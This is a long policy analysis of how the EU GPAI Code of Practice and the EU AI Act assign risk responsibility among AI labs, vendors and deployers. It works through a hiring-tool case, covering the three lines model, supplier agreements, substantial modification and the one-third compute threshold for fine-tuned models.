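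More than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026), which explains how to interpret Commitment 8. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for that measure. It also sets implementation priorities for all three measures and notes how they reflect best practice in other safety-critical industries.

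The legal analysis uses the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also applies the general principles of EU law of proportionality and *effet utile* (reading a rule so that it has practical effect).

These methods can lead to different answers. Suppose that a lab's vice president for safety sits on its executive board but takes orders from the head of research, who also sets her budget. Under the ordinary meaning of the rule, she complies because she does not run research. The surrounding text counts against the arrangement, because under Measure 8.2 the company's management bodies oversee how her resources are allocated, and Measure 8.3 lists sufficient independence as a sign of a healthy risk culture. The rule's purpose also counts against it, since the ban makes little sense if the head of research can overrule her. A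 cautious company would have her report to the chief executive and the board's risk committee, as Schuett recommends for a chief risk officer.

### Evidence that the model works

Surveys of internal auditors suggest that many organisations use the three lines model. Schuett cites a 2015 survey by Huibers of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% of whom reported that their organisation followed it. The figure leaves out respondents who did not know the model, so the true share was probably lower. In a 2021 survey by Bantleon and colleagues of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% had adopted it, and the share was 96% in financial institutions. In 2022, Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or AI labs had adopted the model, although the big technology companies did appear to have internal auditors.

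These surveys measure how common the model is. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. Carcello and colleagues (2020) surveyed 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited business units with unaudited units of the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk.

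Comparing units inside one company rules out differences between companies as the explanation. But the study measured managers' perceptions, and an audit could reassure a manager without making the unit any safer. The auditors may also have picked the units with the most obvious problems, where improvement was easiest. Other studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger controls and better detection of fraud. Andersen, Sax and Giannozzi (2022) found that among Denmark's 500 largest companies, those that followed first- and second-line practices more closely tended to perform better financially, but this has little bearing on harm to people outside the company.

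Schuett suggests that evidence is lacking partly because researchers cannot run randomised trials on how companies organise themselves, and partly because the three lines model varies so much between companies that comparisons are difficult. (He credits the second point to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.) A company probably wouldn't let a researcher choose its board structure at random, but a smaller trial looks possible. Internal auditors with limited staff cannot examine every AI project at once, so a company could randomly choose which projects they examine first and compare the number of incidents in each group. Even a good study of banks might not apply to AI companies, which do more research and whose products carry a wider range of risks.

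Schuett considers past scandals at companies that used the three lines model weak evidence against it, because those companies may have implemented it badly. He also considers the model's lasting popularity weak evidence in its favor, because companies may have kept it out of habit.

### Objections and replies

The best-known objection is that the model gives a false sense of security. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018) write that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". A research lead who knows that a risk officer and an auditor will check his work may test less carefully. Schuett replies that confusion already exists without the model, for example when two teams each assume that the other has covered a risk. The model gives companies a systematic way to assign such work, and internal auditors can look for any gaps that remain. He admits that there is no public data on how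 many AI incidents such gaps have caused. The Code partly meets the objection by giving the people involved different tasks. Neither Schuett's reply nor the Code establishes whether research leads become less careful once someone else checks their work, which would be worth measuring.

Zhivitskaya (2015) warns that the second line may not realise it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. This could easily happen at an AI lab, where the research team runs the tests and writes the summary. The Code partly addresses this, because the monitoring executive's task includes conducting risk assessments and Measure 8.2 covers access to information and computing power. With both, her staff can test the model themselves. They still might not learn which tests the research team abandoned unless somebody on that team reports it.

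Arndorfer and Minto (2015) list further weaknesses. Companies often reward the first line more for profit than for caution, and second-line staff may be too close to the people they monitor or lack the skills to challenge them. The skills problem is hard to reconcile with Schuett's advice that AI companies should generally not give second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics or policy teams, which he says rarely see risk management as their job. At many labs, the safety team may be the only group outside product development that understands the models well enough to find a flaw in a test. Schuett also mentions training such teams for the wider role, which seems better if the alternative is a risk team that cannot follow the research.

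Critics in other industries also complain that internal auditors step in too late or side with management. Schuett replies that this depends on how a company sets up its audit function and whom it hires. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to fault, because a defender can blame any failure on poor implementation. The reply would be stronger if Schuett specified in advance what good implementation looks like. Measure 8.1 is more useful here because an outsider can check whether the chief risk officer also runs research.

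Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line of regulators and external auditors. Schuett reports the counterargument that more lines would overcomplicate the model. In the EU, the AI Office now plays a role similar to a fourth line for the most capable models. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the labs.

### Responsibilities without stages

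Both Schuett's lines and the Code's four responsibilities divide people by the type of risk work they do, not by lifecycle stage. The Code refers to stages mainly to schedule the work. Companies run lighter tests at points they choose during development, complete a full risk assessment before release and monitor the model afterwards. One advantage of this arrangement is that a single executive can be responsible for a risk from the first training run to an incident after release, and cannot claim that it passed to someone else along the way.

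Gaps can still open among the managers below that executive. The Code suggests dividing their responsibilities by research area or by product. For example, a lab's data team might filter texts about dangerous viruses out of the training data, and a product team might later fine-tune the model on biology journals for drug companies. The data manager owns the filter and the product manager owns the drug-company product, but neither is responsible for running the filter on the journals, even though all four responsibilities have been assigned. The risk officer might catch the problem if her monitoring covers data added after the main training run.

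The gap could be wider if the head of research owns the model's risks until release and the head of product owns them afterwards. The Code permits this because it assigns ownership to "suitable members" of the executive team, but Schuett warned against such a split. There is also a gap at retirement. A company that signs the Code must protect a model from theft until it publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them, but Measure 8.1 does not specify who orders the deletion or checks that no copy remains. A company could look for these gaps by drawing a grid with the lifecycle stages and handovers as rows and the four responsibilities as columns, then writing a name in every cell.

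Testing involves many smaller decisions that such a grid could miss. Martino Lena argues that companies choose what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy to make these choices visible. Measure 7.2 already requires companies to explain to the AI Office how they decided to proceed with a model, but that explanation may not identify who decided, weeks earlier, that the model had resisted enough attempts at misuse for testing to stop.

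The scheme also covers only one company at a time. In the hiring case, Commitment 8 could apply to the lab but not to the vendor's ranking tool or the retailer's use of it, because the chapter covers models, not the systems built on them. A separate part of the Code deals with the handover from lab to vendor. A lab that signs it must publish contact details for requests and normally answer a vendor's request for necessary information about the model within 14 days.

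For the wider chain, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that each company take on the risk work for which it has enough information and capability to act usefully, or substantially more than the others have. On this basis, the lab would check its training data and the vendor would check its hiring records. It is less clear who should test the tool on shop staff, since the vendor does not have the applicants and the retailer probably does not have the expertise. The Profile also advises companies further down the chain to ask their suppliers for the information they need, but the retailer might not think to ask whether the vendor had tested the tool only on applicants for office jobs.

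## How the EU AI Act divides duties between provider and deployer

The EU AI Act has duties for both the hiring tool's vendor and the retailer, neither of which the Code of Practice covers. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI. The main duties for hiring systems start on 2 December 2027. No authority has enforced them yet, so the text is evidence of how legislators meant to divide the work, not of how companies divide it.

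The EU AI Act places most duties on the provider. The deployer has fewer, which concern how it uses the system. The relevant articles are Article 10 on data, Article 14 on human oversight, Article 17 on quality management, Article 26 on deployers, Article 53 on general-purpose models, Article 72 on post-market monitoring and Article 73 on serious incidents. The Commission publishes the current wording of each.

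According to the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. The vendor, as the provider, can therefore experiment with its hiring records, but once it sells a version of the tool, it must be able to show that it properly chose and checked the records behind that version.

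### Duties at each stage

| Stage | Duty | Who has it in the hiring case | Organisation or person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sourcing | Publish a summary of the model's training content and follow a copyright policy (Art. 53) | Lab | Organisation |
| Training | Document the model and tell firms that build on it what it can and cannot do (Art. 53) | Lab | Organisation |
| Fine-tuning | Check the origin, biases and gaps of the data (Art. 10) | Vendor | Organisation |
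| Testing | Write down the test procedures and how often to run them (Art. 17) | Vendor | Organisation, with written responsibilities for managers and staff |
| Deployment | Design the tool so that people can oversee and stop it (Art. 14) | Vendor | Organisation |
| Deployment | Assign human oversight (Art. 26) | Retailer | **Competent people** |
| Deployment | Tell applicants about the tool (Art. 26) | Retailer | Organisation |
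| Monitoring | Keep the logs it controls (Arts. 19 and 26) | Vendor and retailer | Organisation |
| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on how the tool performs (Art. 72) | Vendor | Organisation |
| Monitoring | Watch the tool in use and report risks (Art. 26) | Retailer | Organisation |
| Monitoring | Report and investigate serious incidents (Art. 73) | Vendor | Organisation |
| Retirement | Suspend use if the tool may be dangerous (Art. 26) | Retailer | Organisation |

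Under Article 10, the vendor's training, validation and testing data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's intended purpose. The Act's definition of "intended purpose" covers the instructions for use, the technical documentation and the sales materials. If the vendor promises rankings for any job in its brochure, its data must represent people who apply to work in shops. If all of the vendor's materials limit the tool to office jobs, the retailer breaks its own duty to follow the instructions when it ranks shop applicants. Responsibility for a mismatch between the data and the applicants therefore depends on what the vendor wrote, and is less clear if the brochure and the instructions disagree. If the retailer controls the input data, such as the CVs, it must also make sure that this data is relevant and representative.

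A serious incident can be a death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A ranking tool that illegally discriminated against older applicants would probably fall into the last category. Under Article 73, the vendor would have to report this to the authority in the country where it happened as soon as it established a probable causal link, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of infrastructure. The vendor must then investigate, and must inform the authority before altering the tool in a way that could obscure the cause.

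If the retailer identifies the incident, it must immediately tell the vendor and then the authority. If it cannot reach the vendor, the reporting rules apply to the retailer instead. The Act rarely makes another party responsible like this when a handover fails.

The Act gives less attention to retiring a system. Article 17 lists 13 aspects of a provider's quality management system, from data handling to incident reports, but none of them covers taking a system out of service. Providers must take corrective action when something is wrong. Under Article 26, the retailer must suspend the tool if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a risk, but it won't have that reason if it never hears of the fault.

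### Where the Act requires a person

A provider or deployer can be an individual, but in the hiring case all three are companies. Article 17 comes closest to requiring an accountable owner inside the vendor. It requires an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for every aspect of quality management. The European Commission confirms in its FAQ that the Act requires no particular internal governance beyond this and no "AI officer". A vendor could apparently comply by making a committee responsible for everything, but because the framework must be in writing, an inspector could see that no individual was accountable for testing.

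A European standard may make this stricter. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes prEN 18286, an October 2025 draft that turns Article 17 into controls an auditor can check. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the draft asks providers to assign responsibility to top management and define roles throughout the organisation. The *Quality management system guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has a chapter on the accountability framework. Following these documents would not necessarily put one named person in charge of each task.

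Under Article 26, the retailer must assign oversight to individual people ("natural persons"), not just to an organisation, and they must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Article 14, the vendor must enable them to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override a ranking, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other biometric data, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

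Assigning someone to oversee an AI system does not settle who is accountable for it. Suppose the retailer assigns oversight to a recruiter at its head office. She can reject a bad ranking, but the duty to suspend the tool belongs to the company, and Article 26 leaves the company free to organise its own staff. If she notices that the tool keeps ranking older applicants at the bottom, the retailer may have nobody responsible for deciding whether to stop using it in every shop. The retailer could give her that power, or name the executive who has it and require a decision within a day or two.

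Some deployers may not realise that they have duties at all. In *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a consultant who helps deployers of high-risk systems prepare for the Act describes repeatedly seeing them treat Article 26 as "the vendor's job". This is one person's experience with clients who had already asked for help, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. Companies that never sought advice could well be worse prepared.

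### When the duties start

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changed the Act's timetable. The main dates, from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, are:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models, and most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the rest, including fines for makers of general-purpose models and the duty to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot |
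| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices |

The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat the postponement as a general pause. In the hiring case, though, only the lab's duties in the first table already apply. The vendor and the retailer must already avoid the prohibited practices, such as using AI to infer employees' emotions at work.

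The amending law did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, so they have formally applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so the articles seem to have no effect until then. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for monitoring plans, which would give vendors three months to use them.

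Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amending law clarified the grace period for systems already on the market. According to the Commission, the high-risk rules apply to an older system only if someone significantly modifies it. A vendor that starts selling its ranking tool before December 2027 might therefore avoid the rules as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. This could discourage the vendor from improving the tool.

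### The written agreement with suppliers

The vendor did not train the underlying model, so it needs help to meet its duties. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25* requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The 2026 amendment added AI models to this list by name. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Other paragraphs of the article determine when a company that changes a system becomes its provider.

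The rule has an open-source exception. A programmer who publishes a free, open-source library for reading CVs does not need an agreement with the vendor. But the exception does not cover general-purpose models, so a lab that releases an open-source model still needs one. This fits awkwardly with Article 53, which exempts providers of open-source models without systemic risk from having to give documentation to the firms that build on them. A vendor could download such a model without the lab's knowledge, and it is hard to see who would then sign the agreement.

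The AI Office may publish free, voluntary contract terms for these agreements. Article 25's trade secret clause refers only to paragraphs 2 and 3, so a supplier that wants to withhold something under paragraph 4 would have to rely on the Act's non-binding introduction or on other law.

Paragraph 4 contains no remedy for a vendor whose supplier refuses to help. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets the vendor complain that a lab has broken its duties under Articles 53 to 55, but not that it has broken Article 25. The Commission treats complaints as confidential but does not accept anonymous ones, so a small vendor that depends on one lab may hesitate to use the channel.

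### What suppliers need to pass on

Schnurr (2026) lists the information a supplier might have to share for six of the provider's duties. He wrote the paper, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, and presents the lists as initial proposals for discussion. The last column applies them to the hiring tool.

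| Provider's duty | What a supplier might share | What the vendor would want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Art. 9) | Intended purpose, known risks, safeguards and the scope of tests | Did the lab test the model on judging people? |
| Data governance (Art. 10) | General content of the data, quality checks, known gaps and bias results | Did a filter remove writing by non-native speakers? |
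| Accuracy, robustness and security (Art. 15) | Average performance, how it varies, what makes it worse, and vulnerabilities | Does the model read some CV formats badly? |
| Record-keeping (Art. 12) | Whether the supplier keeps logs, and access to them if the vendor suspects a risk | Which version of the model ranked this applicant? |
| Post-market monitoring (Art. 72) | Significant changes, new risks, updates and patches | When will the lab replace the model? |
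| Serious incidents (Art. 73) | Incidents in other systems that use the same input, and recall decisions | Has another firm's tool built on this model discriminated? |

The vendor can request some of this information when it needs it, which Schnurr calls a "pull". The vendor would not know to ask about an incident at another company, so the lab would have to volunteer that information, which is a "push". Schnurr recommends that agreements combine the two. The vendor also needs to share information with the lab, which may not know that the vendor's applicants have run into a problem with the lab's model.

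These flows break down when the vendor has no direct contact with the supplier. Many companies use a model through a cloud service, so the vendor has a contract with the cloud company and may have none with the lab. Paragraph 4 refers only to agreements between the provider and each third party, which suggests that information should go straight from the lab to the vendor. Schnurr argues that this is unworkable in a long supply chain and that information should instead pass through existing contracts, from the lab to the cloud company and then to the vendor. He admits that the Act largely leaves open what the lab owes the cloud company, so this approach would depend on their contract. The lab would still have its general duty under Article 53 to document its model, but that documentation may not cover hiring.

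Web services are a harder case. Suppose the vendor adds an AI agent that looks up applicants' former employers with a search engine. The connection exists only while the agent is running, and the search company may not know it is helping to rank job applicants. Schnurr thinks a written agreement is infeasible here. The open-source exception would not normally apply, because a free web service is usually not under an open-source licence.

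Logs can go missing for a similar reason. The vendor and the retailer each have to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the cloud company has the only record of which model version produced a ranking, neither has to keep it. The vendor could close this gap by making access to those logs a condition of the cloud contract.

Schnurr would limit paragraph 4 to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew about such a use and accepted it. These limits would protect a search company that doesn't know about the hiring tool, but a lab selling through a cloud company would also owe the vendor nothing under paragraph 4. The paper appeared in a series that CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to, and some of them sell AI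 services that others build on. Schnurr alone is responsible for his conclusions, and some of them go against suppliers' interests, such as his warning that voluntary cooperation may fail after a serious incident. Still, his narrower reading would leave the vendor with the same duties and fewer companies obliged to help.

### When the party with the duty cannot see the evidence

The main objection to the Act's division of duties is that the company that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, gives the example of a retailer whose hiring filter screens out a candidate. Companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds behind a particular result. Hosted models also change, so a system tested in spring may behave differently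 by autumn. If the candidate complains, the retailer may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

Better logs would solve only part of this problem. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons a company using AI may be unaware of a risk. A supplier may keep the risk secret to protect its business, may not know about it, or may have built a part that is harmless until someone combines it with another. Written agreements help most with risks that suppliers keep secret. Finding risks that come from combining parts requires testing the whole system, and the vendor is best placed to do that because it assembles the parts.

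Reed and colleagues propose that regulators allocate responsibility according to each party's knowledge, control, contribution to the risk and capacity to prevent harm. The company whose activity is already regulated, such as a bank, would keep primary responsibility, but developers and integrators would also answer for the risks they shape. Microsoft funded the research, but this gives little reason to doubt the proposal, which would, if anything, expose large suppliers such as Microsoft to more regulation.

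The proposal's four criteria assign responsibility more clearly for some failures in the hiring case than for others. If the lab's data filter removed most writing by non-native speakers, the lab is responsible under all four, because it created the problem, could have known about it, controlled the filter and could have fixed it. The Act holds the lab responsible less directly, since the vendor has the duty to check for bias and the lab mainly has to supply information. If instead the vendor tested the tool for office jobs and the retailer used it for shop staff, both contributed, each had half of the relevant information, and either could have prevented the harm by asking one question. The criteria then suggest that both are responsible, which is fair when a regulator reviews a failure afterwards but doesn't settle beforehand which company has to run the test.

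Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, uses similar criteria: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. He argues that the Act already largely reflects them. For instance, the lab controls how it trains the model, and the retailer controls whether a human checks the rankings. This is a reasonable defence of the broad division, but control can shift with every update while the Act's categories stay the same.

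### The case for a single answerable provider

The strongest argument for giving one company most of the duties is that a regulator investigating the ranking tool can start with the vendor, without first working out which of several suppliers caused a fault. The regulator can do this because a high-risk system must carry its provider's contact details, and the provider must register it in an EU database and sign a declaration that it complies. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists "clear accountability for providers" as one aim of incident reporting and adds that users are accountable only to a certain extent.

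This also resembles product safety law, where, as Teichmann notes, manufacturers have the main duties because they control the design. A manufacturer may use parts made by others, but it chooses them and decides whether the finished product is fit to sell. Similarly, the vendor can compare labs and refuse to build on a model whose maker won't disclose enough. Schnurr expects this to encourage agreements, because providers will prefer suppliers that help them comply. If responsibility were spread across the chain, each company would have less reason to press the others for evidence.

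This works only if the vendor has bargaining power. A start-up that needs one particular model may have to accept whatever terms the lab offers, and Schnurr acknowledges that differences in power and information can prevent the parties from settling everything by contract. Reed and colleagues object that placing the full burden on one party makes it liable for matters outside its knowledge and control. Their objection is a good reason to require more from suppliers, but not to drop the single provider. Their own proposal keeps one company primarily responsible, so they disagree with the Act mainly about how much the other parties should be required to do.

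The vendor also has full control over whether to sell. If the lab won't record which version of its model is running, the vendor can choose another model or keep the tool off the market. It is fair to hold the vendor responsible for that choice even when it could not have known about a particular flaw in the lab's data. The lab should also have to answer for the flaw itself, and paragraph 4 would do more to ensure this if it applied to labs that sell through a cloud company.

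## When fine-tuning or a new use changes the provider

A company's role under the EU AI Act can change after a sale. A retailer that buys the ranking tool starts out as a deployer, but if it changes the tool enough, it becomes the provider and takes over the vendor's duties. A company that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can also become that model's provider, under a separate test.

### Three ways to become the provider

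Under Article 25(1) of the EU AI Act, the retailer becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on the ranking tool, although the two companies can agree in their contract that the vendor keeps the duties. The retailer also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification to the tool and the tool remains high-risk. The exception for contracts appears only in the rule on names and trademarks, so the retailer probably can't use a contract to leave the duties with the vendor after modifying the tool.

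A company can also become a provider by giving an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a company that licenses a general chat assistant and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the assistant a job description, CVs and a prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist. Although the company has not altered the assistant technically, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because the Act classes this use as high-risk.

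### What the first provider hands over

After any of these changes, the vendor is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system". It presumably remains the provider of the copies its other customers use. It must cooperate closely with the retailer and give it the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. This applies especially to the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The 2026 amendment added a list of what the help includes, where relevant:

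- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- the system's known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

If the retailer adapts the tool to choose which shop assistants to promote, the vendor might have to disclose that the tool underrates people with gaps in their employment history, and let the retailer run its own tests. The article sets no deadline for this, and the vendor can still protect its trade secrets.

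The vendor can help only if it knows about the change, and Schnurr finds no direct duty in the Act for the retailer to notify the vendor. The retailer may not realise it has become the provider. The vendor then believes it is still the provider of the retailer's copy, and nobody carries out the new conformity assessment. The sales contract could require the retailer to give notice before any change, and each company's responsibility chart could include a row for deciding whether a change is substantial.

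The first provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exception seems not to help the vendor, whose tool was high-risk from the start. It suits the maker of a general assistant, who can prohibit its use in recruitment in the terms of use. Schnurr notes that it is unclear what form the statement must take, or whether the maker needs technical safeguards to back it up. It is also unclear whether a maker that opts out might still owe help under the Act's rule on written agreements with suppliers, because that rule has no such exception.

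Ruling out high-risk uses has another advantage for the maker. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly usable and does not exclude high-risk uses. The assistant's maker would then have a provider's full duties, and a company that used the assistant for hiring would only be a deployer. If the maker excludes hiring, the company becomes the provider and cannot claim the maker's help under Article 25(2). One sentence in the terms of use can move most of the duties to the company that knows less about the assistant. That is reasonable if the company had read the exclusion and still built a recruiting tool.

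### What counts as a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee or plan and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies its assessed purpose. If a system keeps learning after its sale, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count. Schnurr traces the idea to the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules. The guide's rule of thumb is that a change is substantial if it takes a product outside its original risk assessment and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. The provider must then assess the product again, but need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

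Schnurr's main example resembles the hiring case. A retailer buys a tool that has passed an assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its human resources (HR) department then uses the tool to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification. He also describes four variants that are harder to classify. The table gives arguments on each side:

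| Change | Why it might be substantial | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its jobs, with no new data or features | Nobody assessed the tool for those applicants | The software is the same and the use is still recruitment |
| The retailer retrains the tool on the last 12 months of applications | Accuracy may shift between demographic groups | The data is of the same kind, and the assessment may have allowed for retraining |
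| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist | Different people reach the shortlist, so the risks may change | The vendor supplied these settings for customers to use |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Accuracy changes significantly | The assessment may have anticipated upgrades |

Wider use is the most difficult variant, because the definition refers to a change to the system and here only the use has changed. On a literal reading, the retailer remains a deployer, though it may be breaking its duty to follow the instructions. But the extra applicants face the same risk of a bad ranking whether the retailer is classed as a deployer or a provider. Schnurr wants guidance on how far a company can expand a system's purpose within one listed use, such as recruitment, before the change counts as significant.

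Whether retraining or a new cut-off changes the provider depends largely on what the vendor wrote beforehand. If the vendor's assessment provides for yearly retraining and sets a maximum gap in error rates between groups, retraining within that limit should not count as a substantial modification. The vendor could also state the range of cut-offs it has tested. If the vendor replaces the model, it remains the provider, and the only legal question is whether it must assess the tool again. The retailer still needs to know, because its managers may be relying on rankings that now work differently.

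Vendors can influence who becomes the provider because, as Schnurr points out, they choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. A broad assessment requires more testing but covers more of what customers are likely to do. A narrow one saves the vendor money, but customers become providers sooner. Before buying, a retailer should ask which changes the assessment covers, since it can make those without taking on the vendor's duties.

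A series of minor updates can also add up to a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office consider a periodic check for this, though he would weigh it against the extra work. Without such a check, a vendor could replace most of a tool piece by piece and never reassess it.

The Commission has promised guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. In June 2026, Schnurr described them as forthcoming. Mayer Brown's survey of new guidance at the end of July covers high-risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency, but neither of these subjects. The duties for hiring tools do not start until December 2027, so the guidelines could still arrive in time. But vendors are already deciding how broadly to assess the tools they will sell then, and they have to guess which changes will count as substantial modifications.

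### Four connected systems in a hospital

Schnurr also imagines a hospital that links four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate to suggest doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward and raises the alarm sooner for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds and plan discharges.

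A's vendor releases a routine update that makes A more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor declared this kind of update in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But C's vendor tested C's alarms against A's old ratings. If A now rates some patients lower, C will raise the alarm later for them, although nobody has changed C.

A's vendor improved its product and may not know that C depends on it, while C's vendor changed nothing. Schnurr leaves open who should answer for the result, but points to the rules on supplier agreements and post-market monitoring as particularly relevant. The hospital is probably best placed to catch the problem, because it connected the systems and can see all four. It could require vendors to announce updates, and it could name one person who must approve each update after checking the systems that depend on it. Many hospitals would lack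 the expertise to retest C themselves, so their contracts would also need to require C's vendor to help.

### Assistants and agents that end up doing high-risk work

In another of Schnurr's cases, a company licenses a general assistant for all its employees. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills and experience. Schnurr thinks it is unclear whether this makes the company the provider of a high-risk system.

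According to Mayer Brown, under the draft guidelines on classification, output that refers a person to relevant data could count as preparatory and fall outside the high-risk rules, but a specific recommendation or evaluation would not. A plain summary would then probably fall outside the rules, a ranking probably would not, and a comparison could go either way. A recruiter might therefore move from a preparatory use to a high-risk one between prompts. The company could become a provider without anyone in authority having decided that it should, and it could hardly carry out a conformity assessment of an assistant it did not build.

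Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers. It might cover university lecturers who use an assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then mark the exams by hand. A company can reduce its own uncertainty by writing a rule on what staff may ask the assistant to do with CVs and making a named head of recruitment accountable for it.

An agent may contribute to a high-risk purpose even if no prompt specified it. Schnurr describes a maker that adds planning and the use of external tools to its assistant, which is already connected to a customer's internal systems. The agent's actions may then serve such a purpose, although no operator deployed it for that. For example, a shop manager might ask an agent to fill next month's rota, and the agent might use attendance records to decide who gets extra hours. The draft guidelines count work allocation as part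 of managing workers, an area where AI can be high-risk.

Article 25 assumes that somebody modified the system's purpose, but here nobody chose to. The European Commission's FAQ on the Act confirms that the existing definitions cover agents, but describes the Commission's regulatory thinking about them as "only preliminary". It is therefore unclear whether the maker or its customer is the provider. If the maker never excluded high-risk uses, then under the draft guidelines it would probably be the provider from the start. If it did exclude them, the customer is the obvious candidate, even though it may only have installed an upgrade.

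Dividing the duties according to what each party controls would be fairer. The maker added the agent's autonomy, so it should answer for whether the agent stops when a task becomes high-risk. The customer decides which records the agent can read, so it should answer for that access and name an accountable owner for it. The Commission's final transparency guidelines of July 2026 help the people affected a little, because providers must design agents that disclose whom they are acting for. An employee or applicant who deals with the agent would at least know which company to complain to.

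### The one-third test for models

A different test applies to the general-purpose model inside the tool. The Act does not specify when a company that modifies such a model becomes its provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the modifier becomes the provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The lab's own later changes do not create a new model.

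If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 arithmetic operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 (about 3.3 × 10^22) for any other general-purpose model.

For certain large language models, the European Commission (2025) approximates training compute as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) processed in training. If the lab's model has 70 billion parameters and the lab trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24.

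The vendor fine-tunes this model on 200,000 hiring records of 1,500 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 900 million tokens. The table compares this light fine-tune with two larger ones:

| Modification | Compute used | Share of original | Provider if the original figure is known? | Provider if it is unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fine-tune, 900 million tokens | 3.8 × 10^20 | 0.006% | No | No |
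| Larger fine-tune, 100 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10^22 | 0.7% | No | Yes |
| Heavy retraining, 6 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 | 40% | Yes | Yes |

When a modifier retrains the whole model, the number of parameters is the same on both sides and cancels out, so the test depends only on the number of tokens. To become the model's provider, the vendor would need about 1.1 billion hiring records, more than any recruitment company is likely to have.

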